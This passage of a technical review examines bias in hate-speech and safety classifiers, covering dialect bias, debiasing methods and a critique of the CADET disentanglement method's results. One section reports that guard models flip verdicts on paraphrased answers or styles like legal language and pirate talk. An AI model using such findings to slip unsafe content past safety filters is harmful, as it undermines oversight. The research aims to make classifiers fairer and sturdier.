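Dialect is a clearer case of style than identity terms are, because people can say the same thing in two dialects. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card et al., 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English can mean "I saw him yesterday". The Perspective toxicity classifier scored the first sentence at 95% and the second at 6%.

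The team studied two widely used collections of tweets. Neither records dialect, so they estimated it from the words with a model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. Classifiers trained on these collections then made very different errors in the two dialects:

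| Label | Wrongly assigned, African American English | Wrongly assigned, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Abusive (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was nonetheless more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. This was possible only because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that flags nearly all of them usually matches the labels. Accuracy by dialect would have made this classifier look biased in the opposite direction.

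The labels are doubtful too. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text. The share fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the tweets were the same in all three conditions, so a good part of the link between dialect and "offensive" comes from how people read the tweets. This is the measurement error discussed earlier, and the error-rate penalty is the wrong choice for it.

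### Debiased training, filtering and relabelling

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used a large version of RoBERTa to compare three remedies on the second collection's 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets.

*Debiased training* fits two models together, one on the tweet's estimated dialect alone and the other, the full model, on the whole tweet. When dialect alone predicts the label, the full model gains little by learning the same clue, so it should learn others. Only the full model remains after training.

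*Data filtering* drops texts that are too easy to classify, on the theory that simple shortcuts make them easy. AFLite removes tweets that simple linear classifiers get right. DataMaps tracks RoBERTa's confidence during training and can keep only the tweets that were hardest to learn. Both methods kept a third of the data, so the team also trained on a random third for comparison.

*Relabelling* changes the data instead. GPT-3, prompted with four example translations, translated each African American English tweet labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the translation harmless, the original tweet was relabelled harmless too. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels (12%).

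The last three columns of the table come from a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race.

| Training data or method | F1 | False positive rate, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 92.3 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Debiased training | 92.3 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
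| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 1.59 |
| Hardest third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled tweets | 91.6 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Debiased training had almost no effect. Training on only the hardest third of the data lowered the false positive rate but worsened the ratio between the two groups of authors. Relabelling did best on both measures, but training on a random third of the data, with no attempt to reduce bias, had already lowered the ratio to 1.60, so less of the improvement is due to relabelling itself. The reported false positive rates are too low for every method, because flagging a harmless tweet counts as correct if annotators wrongly marked it as toxic. For the same reason, the small drop in F1 after relabelling may not be a real loss.

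The objection to relabelling is that translation can erase meaning. In one published example, GPT-3 replaced a slur, which in African American English often means "man", with "guy". As with any reclaimed slur, that reading is fair only if the writer belongs to the group the slur targets. A translator that softens hostility along with dialect can also hide a threat or an insult. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the relabelled tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 new labels would be wrong. They warn that GPT-3's training data probably included little of the dialect and that language models sometimes produce toxic text. They advise against using the method in practice and recommend human translations and annotators who speak the dialect.

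Translating a tweet into white-aligned English also treats that dialect as the neutral form of the other. Telling annotators which dialect they are reading, as in the crowd-work experiment, avoids both problems because the tweet stays unchanged.

### Subtracting the effect of a word

Zhou and colleagues also applied debiased training to words, using a first model given only swear words, slurs and names of minorities. The false positive rate on tweets with swear words dropped from 64.7% to 44.6%, but overall F1 fell from 92.3 to 86.9, because the method discards the real evidence these words provide in many tweets along with the bias.

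Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, try to keep the useful part. In their account, a word affects the prediction along two paths. The direct path runs from the word straight to the prediction, whatever the rest of the post says. The indirect path runs through the combination of the word with its context. Only the direct effect is supposed to go:

1. Look up the suspicious words in a post, using a fixed list.
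2. Compute three scores: one from these words alone (b), one from the whole sentence (x), and one from a combination of the two (e).
3. Merge the three scores into one, Y(e, x, b), and train all of them to predict the label.
4. For a new post, compute the merged score again with the real words but with constants e\* and x\* in place of the other two scores. This estimates what the words would do by themselves.
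5. Subtract: the final score is Y(e, x, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b).

Suppose the scores were merged by addition, a positive total meant "toxic" and both constants were zero. A complaint containing "bullshit" might score 2 from the word alone, −0.5 from the sentence and −1 from the combination, for a total of 0.5, which would flag the post. Subtracting the 2 leaves −1.5, so the post passes. With addition, this subtraction is the same as dropping the words-only score after training, which debiased training already does. Lu and colleagues merge the scores by multiplication, so the subtraction has a different effect.

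The causal graph here describes the parts of the classifier, not how posts are written and labelled. The subtraction removes a word's direct effect on the prediction, but what remains may not be a valid reason for the label. If training has made the sentence score itself sensitive to a slur, the subtraction does not remove that sensitivity.

The tests used the tweets from the previous comparison and 6,000 artificial sentences from another source, 600 of them toxic. The table gives results for RoBERTa-large, with the team's own run of debiased training.

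| Method | F1, all tweets | F1, tweets naming a minority | False positives, tweets naming a minority | False positives, tweets with swear words | Accuracy, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.3 | 89.8 | 10.2% | 64.7% | 92.20% |
| Debiased training | 89.6 | 86.8 | 6.9% | 56.1% | 91.95% |
| Effect subtraction | 92.1 | 86.7 | 3.8% | 58.5% | 92.33% |

Overall F1 stayed about the same, and false positives on tweets that name a minority fell by almost two thirds, but F1 on those tweets also fell. The published rates imply that about 293 of these 602 tweets are harmless, so wrongly flagged tweets fell from 30 to 11, while missed toxic tweets rose from about 33 to 64. Like logit pairing, the method mostly replaced false positives with false negatives on these tweets.

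The result for slurs and other possibly offensive names for minorities is even weaker. The false positive rate fell from 85.7% to 78.6%, but the test set appears to contain only about 14 harmless tweets of this kind, so the difference is a single tweet. Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case for any method based on a word list, and this test can't show whether subtraction helps with them.

On the other source, accuracy rose by about 8 sentences in 6,000, and a program that labelled every sentence non-toxic would already be right on 90%. Lu and colleagues report a larger gain in weighted F1, from 82.2 to 86.4. These F1 figures can't be right if 600 of the sentences are toxic, because an accuracy of 92.33% would then put weighted F1 above 90. They did not test dialect, and they warn that an incomplete word list could create new biases.

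### Adding harmless sentences about the same groups

*Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective* (Zhang, Chen and Yang, 2023) changes the training data instead of the score. Its graph has two confounders. One links a language model's pretraining text to the groups that appear in it. The other links groups to contexts within a dataset. For example, posts from a white supremacist forum mention people of colour mostly to attack them.

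Across nine hate-speech datasets, the team found more than 80 identity words that were strongly associated with the label "hateful". They also looked for suspicious sentence patterns, such as "The wall should" in arguments about the US border. To decide whether a pattern was spurious, they removed it and measured how much the predicted probability of hate fell. A pattern's *relative spuriousness* is the fall for a classifier trained on one dataset minus the average fall for classifiers trained on each of the nine. For example, if the fall is 0.30 for the first classifier and averages 0.05 across the nine, the relative spuriousness is 0.25. Most patterns scored below 0.2, so single words seem to matter more than sentence patterns.

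The first remedy trains BERT on all nine datasets together, with a separate output for each. The second has GPT-3 write harmless sentences containing the identity words, and paraphrases that avoid the suspicious patterns. Several classifiers then vote on whether each new sentence is harmless. Unlike the sexism edits, which removed gender words, this method makes identity words more common in harmless texts.

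Average macro-F1 was 75.3 with ordinary training, 84.0 with joint training, and 86.4 with joint training plus the added sentences. Most of the improvement came from training on more data, while the added sentences contributed 2.5 points. The best competing method, which hides parts of BERT's internal features during training, reached 85.4 without any new text.

Results on a separate test set look more favourable, with macro-F1 rising from 82.5 to 88.5. However, GPT-3 wrote both the added training sentences and the harmless half of that test set, while the hateful half came from an existing dataset. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising GPT-3's writing, without having learned anything about identity terms. Zhang and colleagues also masked the identity words in four sentences that the ordinary classifier had wrongly flagged. Masking changed the predicted probability by an average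 of 0.76 before their intervention and 0.04 after it, which is the desired effect, though four sentences are very few.

### Paraphrases and guard models

A *guard model* is a language model trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found one that gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave a refusal to engage in "unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41.

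The test covered six guard models from the LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A small language model paraphrased a set of answers and checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. The *label flip rate* is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict from the original. It was below 1% for answers that a guard model had confidently called safe, between 24% and 83% for uncertain ones, and between 36% and 75% for those confidently called unsafe.

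These rates overstate how often any one paraphrase changes the verdict. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, about 40% of answers would count as flipped. The paraphrases are also imperfect. One turns "Don't let anyone in" into an instruction to prevent unauthorised access, which is a different request, so a guard model may be right to score it differently.

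The remedy resembles logit pairing but needs no labels and no word list. For the n paraphrases of an answer, with safety scores pᵢ, training minimises

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where p̂ is a common target. The choice of target matters, because a guard model could become perfectly consistent by calling everything safe. Using the mean had roughly that effect and lowered accuracy on a standard safety test. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target by the shape of the scores. With scores of 0.28, 0.30, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.90, the mean is 0.42, but their rule takes the lower quartile, 0.30, so the one paraphrase that looks safe moves towards the others. When a few low scores stand apart, the rule takes the upper quartile.

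Averaged over the six models, flip rates fell by about 58%, and accuracy on the safety test rose by about 2.5%. Part of the fall in flips may be an artefact, because the published average gives equal weight to the three confidence ranges and training moves answers between them. A second experiment shows how large this effect can be. It used *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same number and so changes confidence without changing any verdicts or the total number of flips. The flip rate among ShieldGemma's uncertain answers still dropped from 50% to 3%, which can only have happened because different answers were now in that range.

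The team then used styles that training had not covered, such as legal language and pirate talk. These are the flip rates before and after training:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard, 8B | 58% → 37% | 6% → 10% |
| LLaMA Guard, 1B | 85% → 27% | 13% → 17% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 20% → 17% | 19% → 27% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 27% → 17% | 49% → 30% |
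| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42% → 18% | 10% → 4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 55% → 25% | 12% → 10% |

After training, "unsafe" verdicts became more stable in all six models, but "safe" verdicts became less stable in three. Before training, confident "safe" verdicts already flipped far more often in the marked styles than under ordinary paraphrase. A guard model's consistency across plain paraphrases is therefore a poor guide to how it treats a marked style.

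### Dialect in current filters

Dialect still affects newer systems. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often, on average, for texts in African American English than for matching texts in white mainstream English.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in five dialects of English. The table shows results for two of them, African American English (AAE) and Chicano English, next to those for standard American English.

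| Filter | Harmless flagged: standard | AAE | Chicano | Harmful caught: standard | AAE | Chicano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% |

The effect of dialect on errors varies by classifier and by dialect. NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English. OpenAI's filter almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but caught slightly fewer harmful ones. Indian English made almost no difference to NSFW-T's false positive rate, while Jamaican English lowered it by 7.5 percentage points.

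Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters react to any unusual text by adding random typos to the standard prompts until a language–image model scored them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos left NSFW-T's false positive rate almost unchanged, so its reaction is specific to dialect. Unusual text explains more of the effect on OpenAI's filter. Jamaican English lowered that filter's detection by 4.6 points, and typos at the same distance from the originals lowered it by 2.8.

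No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. For harmless prompts in Chicano English, where NSFW-T did worst, the average similarity between original and translation was 0.61, hardly more than the 0.56 between two different prompts on the same kind of subject. The translations may have changed more than dialect, although a check in which a second model translated them back showed little change in toxicity or meaning.

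The team also retrained the type of network behind NSFW-T on different mixtures of dialects. After training on standard English only, false positive rates in the dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The difference fell to about 0.1 points when 1% of the training prompts (about 40 prompts) were in dialect, and to 5.2 points when 0.5% were. Drawing equal numbers of prompts from every dialect in each training step reduced the 5.2-point difference to 3.0, but this improvement may be due to chance because results varied so much between runs.

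Such a small amount of dialect data was probably enough because the task was easy. The harmful prompts came from a collection of risky prompts and the harmless ones from photo captions, and the retrained classifiers got nearly 100% right once their training data included some dialect. In real posts, annotators' labels already correlate with dialect, so adding more tweets in African American English with their existing labels would reproduce the same bias in the classifier.

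## Separating intent from style inside the model

The methods so far change the training texts, the training objective or the final score. Another group of methods divides the vector that a language model computes from a text into *latent factors*, each of which should stand for one cause of the text, such as the writer's intent or style. This division is called *disentanglement*. The classifier then uses only the factor for intent. If disentanglement works, nobody has to rewrite a text to change its style, because they can change the style factor in its vector instead.

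### PEACE, CATCH and HateWATCH

Researchers at Arizona State University developed this idea for hate speech over several systems. In the earliest, *PEACE*, Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) assume that sentiment and aggression indicate hate on every platform, and call them "causal cues". Two fixed RoBERTa models, one for sentiment and one for aggression, give each word a weight, and a small network merges the two weights. The hate classifier then multiplies its vector for each word by the merged weight. PEACE has no causal graph and does not yet split the vector. The team trained it on one of five data sources at a time and tested it on the other four. Macro-F1 averaged 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the best earlier classifier. However, aggression is largely a matter of tone, so PEACE may make a classifier rely more on style. It made more errors on subtle insults than on open threats,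 and the team acknowledges that the cues are hard to use when hate is implicit.

*Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023) introduces CATCH, which does split the vector. In its causal graph, the platform influences which group a post attacks. That target and a second, platform-independent part produce the post, but only the second part determines the label. CATCH is a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a few random variables and rebuilds the input from them. One variable represents the target and the other represents everything else that matters for hate, and the classifier uses only the second. When trained on one of four platforms and tested on the others, CATCH beat five other systems in 11 of 12 comparisons. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.66, compared with 0.62 for PEACE and 0.65 for GPT-4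 with a few examples in the prompt. On the platform it was trained on, it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.89 for HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities.

CATCH needs target labels, which many datasets lack. Its published settings also multiply the loss for the target by 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001, so it counts only 0.000025 times as much as the loss for hate. Such a small term seems unlikely to separate the two parts.

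HateWATCH, which Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues published in 2024, also separates an invariant part from a part specific to a group or platform, but uses weaker supervision. According to Zhao and colleagues, it uses *contrastive learning*, which moves the vectors of similar texts together and those of dissimilar texts apart. In their tests, HateWATCH reached an F1 of 0.94 on implicit hate in IsHate after training on explicit hate, but only 0.59 to 0.64 on three other datasets.

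### CADET's causal graph

CADET, the newest of these systems, adds style as a separate factor. Zhao and colleagues presented it at the Web Conference in 2026. They assume these arrows:

```
U       ──→  M, T, S, Y
M*      ──→  M, Y
M, T, S ──→  X
```

X, Y, S and U are the text, label, style and context, as before. T is the target, M\* is the writer's true motivation, and M is that motivation as it appears in a particular context. For example, a writer with the same contempt for a group might use slurs on a lax forum and insinuation on a strict one. Since M\* does not depend on the context, a classifier that recovered it should work on every platform.

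Two features of the graph are questionable. Context influences the label directly, so the same motivation can count as hateful on one platform and harmless on another, and a classifier that uses only M\* cannot account for this difference. The graph also has no arrow from target to label, although many of DynaHate's label-changing edits change the target. It can accommodate such edits only if changing the target also changes the motivation, which makes the two hard to separate.

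### Four factors

CADET first uses RoBERTa to turn a post into a vector, from which small networks compute four factors:

| Factor | Form | Label that ties it to its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation, z_m | 768 numbers | Hateful or not |
| Target, z_t | One of a list of groups | Target group |
| Style, z_s | Explicit or implicit | Style |
| Context, z_u | 256 numbers | None |

Other networks combine each of the first three factors with the context factor, and the hate classifier C uses only the resulting z_m. During training, CADET minimises a weighted sum of nine losses. Three are ordinary classification losses for hate, target and style. A fourth, the *KL loss*, keeps each factor close to a simple standard distribution. The other five are supposed to separate the factors.

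**Adversarial loss.** Three small networks try to reconstruct the context from the motivation, target and style factors. If ẑ_u⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reconstruction from factor i, the loss is

Σᵢ ‖ẑ_u⁽ⁱ⁾ − z_u‖².

The three networks learn to make the reconstruction error small. A *gradient reversal layer* reverses the direction of the updates for the rest of the system, which therefore learns to make the reconstruction fail. If the system succeeds, the motivation factor contains no information about the context.

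**Orthogonality loss.** Another set of networks projects each factor into a common space of 128 dimensions. For each pair of projections pᵢ and pⱼ, the loss is the squared cosine of the angle between them,

(pᵢ · pⱼ / ‖pᵢ‖‖pⱼ‖)².

It is 1 if the projections point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. Pairs that include the context count more than the others.

**Reconstruction loss.** The language model BART rebuilds the post from all four factors, and the loss is high if BART gives the post's actual words a low probability. Minimizing this loss should stop the factors from losing the post's meaning.

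**Consistency loss.** CADET flips the style factor from explicit to implicit or the reverse, and leaves the other three factors unchanged. If z_m′ is the motivation factor after the flip, the loss is

‖C(z_m) − C(z_m′)‖²,

which should make the prediction independent of style.

The **cycle loss** measures how well CADET can recover the original post after flipping its style. BART turns the flipped factors into text, then CADET encodes that text again and flips the style back. Recovering the post would be difficult if the first flip had destroyed its meaning.

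Zhao and colleagues found it hard to train with all the losses at once, so they introduced some gradually. The final weights were 3 for the orthogonality loss, 2 for hate classification, 1 each for the style and adversarial losses, 0.1 for the KL loss, and 0.5 for each of the other four.

### Why these losses do not guarantee a separation

Judging from the published formulas, a model could satisfy the losses in several ways without separating intent from style, though training may not lead to any of them.

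The context factor has no platform label attached to it, so only the structure of the losses gives it meaning. If it contained only random noise, it would satisfy the adversarial loss, because noise can't be reconstructed from the other factors, and it would also satisfy the KL loss. The motivation factor could still contain everything about the platform. Reconstruction somewhat encourages the system to put useful information into the context factor, but the motivation factor has 768 numbers, as many as the output of RoBERTa-base, so it has room for most of that information. BART also receives the preceding words of the original post when it predicts the next one, so it needs all of the factors less.

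The orthogonality loss has a similar gap. Suppose the motivation and style factors both consist of the same number v. One network can project it to (v, 0) and the other to (0, v). These vectors are at right angles, so the loss is zero, even though each factor can be recovered exactly from the other.

### When a split is possible

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that this problem arises more generally in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). If the true factors are independent, then without labels or further assumptions, infinitely many other sets of factors fit the data equally well but mix the true ones.

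A two-factor example shows why. Let intent a and style b be independent random numbers, each with a standard normal distribution, and define

a′ = (a + b)/√2,  b′ = (a − b)/√2.

Then a′ and b′ are also independent standard normal numbers. Anyone who knows a′ and b′ can recover a and b, and so can produce exactly the same texts. No amount of unlabelled text can therefore show that a and b, rather than a′ and b′, are the right factors. But a change of style alters both a′ and b′, so a classifier that uses a′ is not invariant to style. The team also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, and found that settings and random starting values often mattered more than the choice of method.

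CADET has labels, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But a hate label only requires the motivation factor to predict hate, so if insults predict hate in the training data, that factor can encode them. A style label doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the style factor to encode style.

The training data make this harder, because the main experiments train on one style at a time. In the DynaHate files of the *Implicit-Explicit Hate Speech Corpus (IE-HSC)*, which Zhao and colleagues share on Hugging Face, every post in the explicit training set has the style label "explicit". The style factor is therefore constant, and BART has no example of how a post changes when its style does. Zhao and colleagues argue that a factor with only two values can generalise even from one style, but training on one style does not determine what effect the second value has.

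For the other datasets, the page lists two style labels that often disagree. One depends on which file a post is in, and the other marks a post as explicit if its six toxicity scores from Perspective average at least 0.4. Only 17.8% of the posts in AbuseEval's explicit test set are explicit by the second label. A style factor trained on that label would capture whatever affects Perspective's scores, including dialect.

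Counterfactual pairs provide the missing information. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), assume pairs x and x̃ that share their content and differ in style. They look for a function g that minimises

E ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are. The first term makes the two outputs in each pair equal. The second prevents the trivial solution in which g gives every text the same output. They prove that the best g contains all of the content and none of the style, even if the content influences the style.

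The proof assumes that the factors are continuous and recoverable from the data, that the number of content factors is known, and that every aspect of style changes in at least some pairs. In text, the factors are only approximately continuous and recoverable. The last condition matters most in practice, because g encodes whatever the edits never change as content. If paraphrases turn rude posts into polite ones but always keep the dialect, the classifier can still rely on dialect.

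CADET has no such pairs. It makes its counterfactuals from its own factors, so a mistake in separating those factors carries over into the counterfactuals. If the motivation factor contains insults, flipping the style factor leaves the insults in place, so the consistency loss can't correct the mistake.

For implicit hate, *Learn from Failure* (2025) uses the mistakes of an ordinary classifier to identify spurious attributes. It then makes the vectors of posts with the same label but opposite attributes more similar. These posts also differ in content, so they are not counterfactual pairs. However, their variation in style comes from the data rather than from the model's own factors. The paper reports better results across datasets than earlier methods.

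### The transfer tests

Zhao and colleagues trained CADET on the explicit part of each of four datasets and tested it on the implicit part, then did the reverse. The table compares CADET's F1 with those of BERT and a program that flags every post. The program's F1 was calculated from the share of hateful posts in the files on Hugging Face.

| Tested on | Share hateful | Flag everything | BERT | CADET |
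|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Implicit part** | | | | |
| IsHate | 67.4% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 35.5% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| AbuseEval | 14.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| DynaHate | 49.6% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.815 |
| **Explicit part** | | | | |
| IsHate | 86.3% | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 70.8% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| AbuseEval | 98.1% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
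| DynaHate | 65.6% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Average | | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The published tests appear to have used these files. This is an inference, but it fits the results on AbuseEval, where BERT's precision at full recall equals the share of hateful posts.

CADET does far better than both comparisons on implicit hate. On explicit hate, DynaHate is the only test where it beats the program that flags everything, and BERT does almost as well there. The paper also gives conflicting F1 scores for CADET on the explicit part of AbuseEval, 0.99 in its table and 0.90 in its text. The text's average of 0.885 for the four explicit tests is correct only with 0.90, and it is practically the same as the average for flagging everything.

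### How many harmless posts CADET flags

F1 leaves out the harmless posts that a classifier passes. The published figures make it possible to estimate the false positive rate, though only roughly, because they are rounded. If p is the share of hateful posts, P the precision and R the recall, the false positive rate is

R × p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P.

For CADET on the explicit part of IsHate, this is 0.91 × 0.863/0.137 × 0.07/0.93, or about 43%. The same calculation for all eight tests gives:

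| Tested on | BERT, hateful flagged | BERT, harmless flagged | CADET, hateful flagged | CADET, harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Implicit part** | | | | |
| IsHate | 100% | 93% | 95% | 6% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 87% | 82% | 78% | 11% |
| AbuseEval | 100% | 100% | 67% | 5% |
| DynaHate | 87% | 40% | 81% | 12% |
| **Explicit part** | | | | |
| IsHate | 49% | 3% | 91% | 43% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 77% | 47% | 89% | 76% |
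| AbuseEval | 44% | about 50% | 100% | about 100% |
| DynaHate | 88% | 15% | 93% | 24% |

On the explicit tests, CADET mostly just flags more posts, both hateful and non-hateful. On IsHate, the two models distinguish hateful from non-hateful posts about equally well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 for BERT and 0.74 for CADET. CADET's F1 is much higher (0.92 against 0.66) because 86% of the posts are hateful. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, CADET's balanced accuracy is lower than BERT's (0.57 against 0.65).

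On the implicit tests, however, CADET flags 5 to 9 percentage points fewer of the hateful posts than BERT on three datasets and 33 points fewer on AbuseEval. But it also flags 28 to 95 points fewer of the harmless ones, which a change of threshold alone is unlikely to explain. If these results hold up, they are the best evidence for the method.

### Are the gains on implicit hate due to the causal split?

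Some of the scores are surprisingly high. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, CADET reached an F1 of 0.79 after training on 1,201 posts from the explicit part, while ElSherief and colleagues' BERT reached only 0.69 after training on implicit hate from the same corpus. A classifier would normally be expected to do better after training on the kind of hate it has to detect. However, the two tests used different splits, so the comparison is loose.

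Class balance may account for part of the gain. AbuseEval's explicit training set has 2,353 posts, only about 28 of them harmless. A classifier trained on it without balancing the classes can do well by flagging everything, as BERT did. Zhao and colleagues gave CADET a sampler that balances the two classes and a loss that gives the rarer class more weight, but trained the other systems with their recommended settings. Training BERT with the same sampler and weights would show how much of the difference is due to balance.

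The IsHate results may have another explanation. The original dataset has 29,116 messages, but the files on Hugging Face contain 62,022 posts from it. The number of harmless posts is almost unchanged at about 17,700, while the number of hateful posts is about 44,300, up from 11,247. The extra posts are probably altered copies of hateful messages, since the version published by Ocampo and colleagues has a field that records how a message was augmented.

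Most of the extra posts are in the implicit files, which contain about 32,500 hateful posts, although IsHate has only 1,238 implicit originals. If the extra posts are altered copies, about 96% of the hateful posts in the implicit test are altered, while nearly all the harmless ones are originals. A classifier could then do well on this test by recognising signs of alteration. It could learn to do this from the explicit training set, which has fewer extra posts, but they also seem to be almost all hateful. It is unknown whether CADET relied on these signs.

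The DynaHate result has fewer problems. The files contain the same number of posts as the dataset in the paper, and about half of the implicit test posts are hateful. BERT already does better than flagging everything, and CADET reduces BERT's false positive rate from about 40% to 12% while losing six points of recall. However, Zhao and colleagues counted DynaHate posts as implicit if they contained no open slurs or epithets, so this test shows that CADET copes with missing slurs, but not necessarily with sarcasm or coded language.

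### Problems with the other systems' scores

The comparison with other hate-speech classifiers is hard to interpret because the results table appears to mix two measures. The table lists a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.46 for HateBERT on the explicit part of AbuseEval, which has 589 posts, about 578 of them hateful. At that recall, HateBERT found about 266 hateful posts. Even if it also flagged all 11 harmless ones, its precision would be 266/277, or 0.96, not 0.48.

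The printed figures for HateXplain, PEACE and HateWATCH are impossible for the same reason. They could be averages over the hateful and harmless classes, which would be much lower, but BERT's and CADET's figures look like results for the hateful class alone. Part of CADET's lead over PEACE and HateWATCH could therefore come from comparing different measures.

ShieldGemma, a guard model, has identical precision, recall and F1 on the implicit and explicit parts of three datasets. On AbuseEval, its precision is 0.25 for both parts, although 14% of the posts are hateful in one and 98% in the other. The table probably repeats one set of results for both parts.

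Llama Prompt Guard 2, which has an F1 of 0.05 or less in every test, shouldn't be in the comparison. It detects prompts that try to override a language model's instructions or safeguards, and an ordinary hateful tweet doesn't do that. Its failure shows only that it has a different purpose, though Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that detectors based on language models are unstable without a causal basis.

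### A loss that should always be zero

Zhao and colleagues also removed the losses one at a time and in groups, and concluded that the consistency loss matters most. Without it, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.75. But according to the published equations, flipping the style leaves the motivation factor unchanged, so z_m′ = z_m. The classifier sees only this factor, which means that

‖C(z_m) − C(z_m′)‖² = ‖C(z_m) − C(z_m)‖² = 0.

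Removing a loss that is always zero should have no effect on training. The program may differ from the equations. For example, it might turn the flipped factors into text and compute a new motivation factor from that text, which would make the loss meaningful. Or the classifier might use *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Two predictions from the same factor would then differ slightly, and the loss would reduce this random variation, which is unrelated to style.

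The other results point to a simpler explanation for the drop:

| Losses removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Consistency | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Consistency and cycle | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Consistency and reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Consistency and six others | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Reconstruction and KL | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

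Removing the consistency loss lowers performance by 24 points, but removing it along with six others lowers it by only 10. Removing the reconstruction loss lowers performance by 13 points, but removing both the reconstruction and KL losses does not lower it at all. If each loss contributed separately, removing more of them would usually make the results worse.

The scores for the full system match those on the explicit part of AbuseEval, so this is probably the test set for the whole table. Since 98.1% of its posts are hateful, flagging posts at random gives a precision of about 0.98. Flagging a random 61% of them would give a recall of 0.61 and an F1 of 0.75, the same as CADET without the consistency loss. The scores therefore reflect how many posts each version flags, and the best strategy is to flag them all. The test set has only about 11 harmless posts, so the table can't show whether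 any of the losses helps CADET distinguish hate from harmless text.

Different random starting values alone might change the number of flagged posts this much. Removing the losses on the implicit part of DynaHate would be more informative, because about half the posts there are harmless and flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.66.

### The test with rewritten tweets

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets as implicit ones and told it to keep the target and the prejudice. They checked the results by hand and kept 375. If they rejected the rest for changing the meaning, GPT-4 failed about 62% of the time, a high rate for a model that was strong at the time. CADET's internal style flip has to do the same task, but nobody checks its results.

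The classifiers trained on explicit hate and then labelled the 375 rewrites. The last column is calculated from the F1 scores.

| System | F1 | Share of rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CADET | 0.76 | 61% |
| HateWATCH | 0.68 | 52% |
| PEACE | 0.63 | 46% |
| HateBERT | 0.56 | 39% |
| HateXplain | 0.55 | 38% |

All 375 rewrites are hateful, so precision is always 1 and an F1 of F corresponds to a recall of F/(2 − F). The scores can't be macro-F1, although the paper calls them that, because without any harmless posts the average over the two classes could not exceed 0.5.

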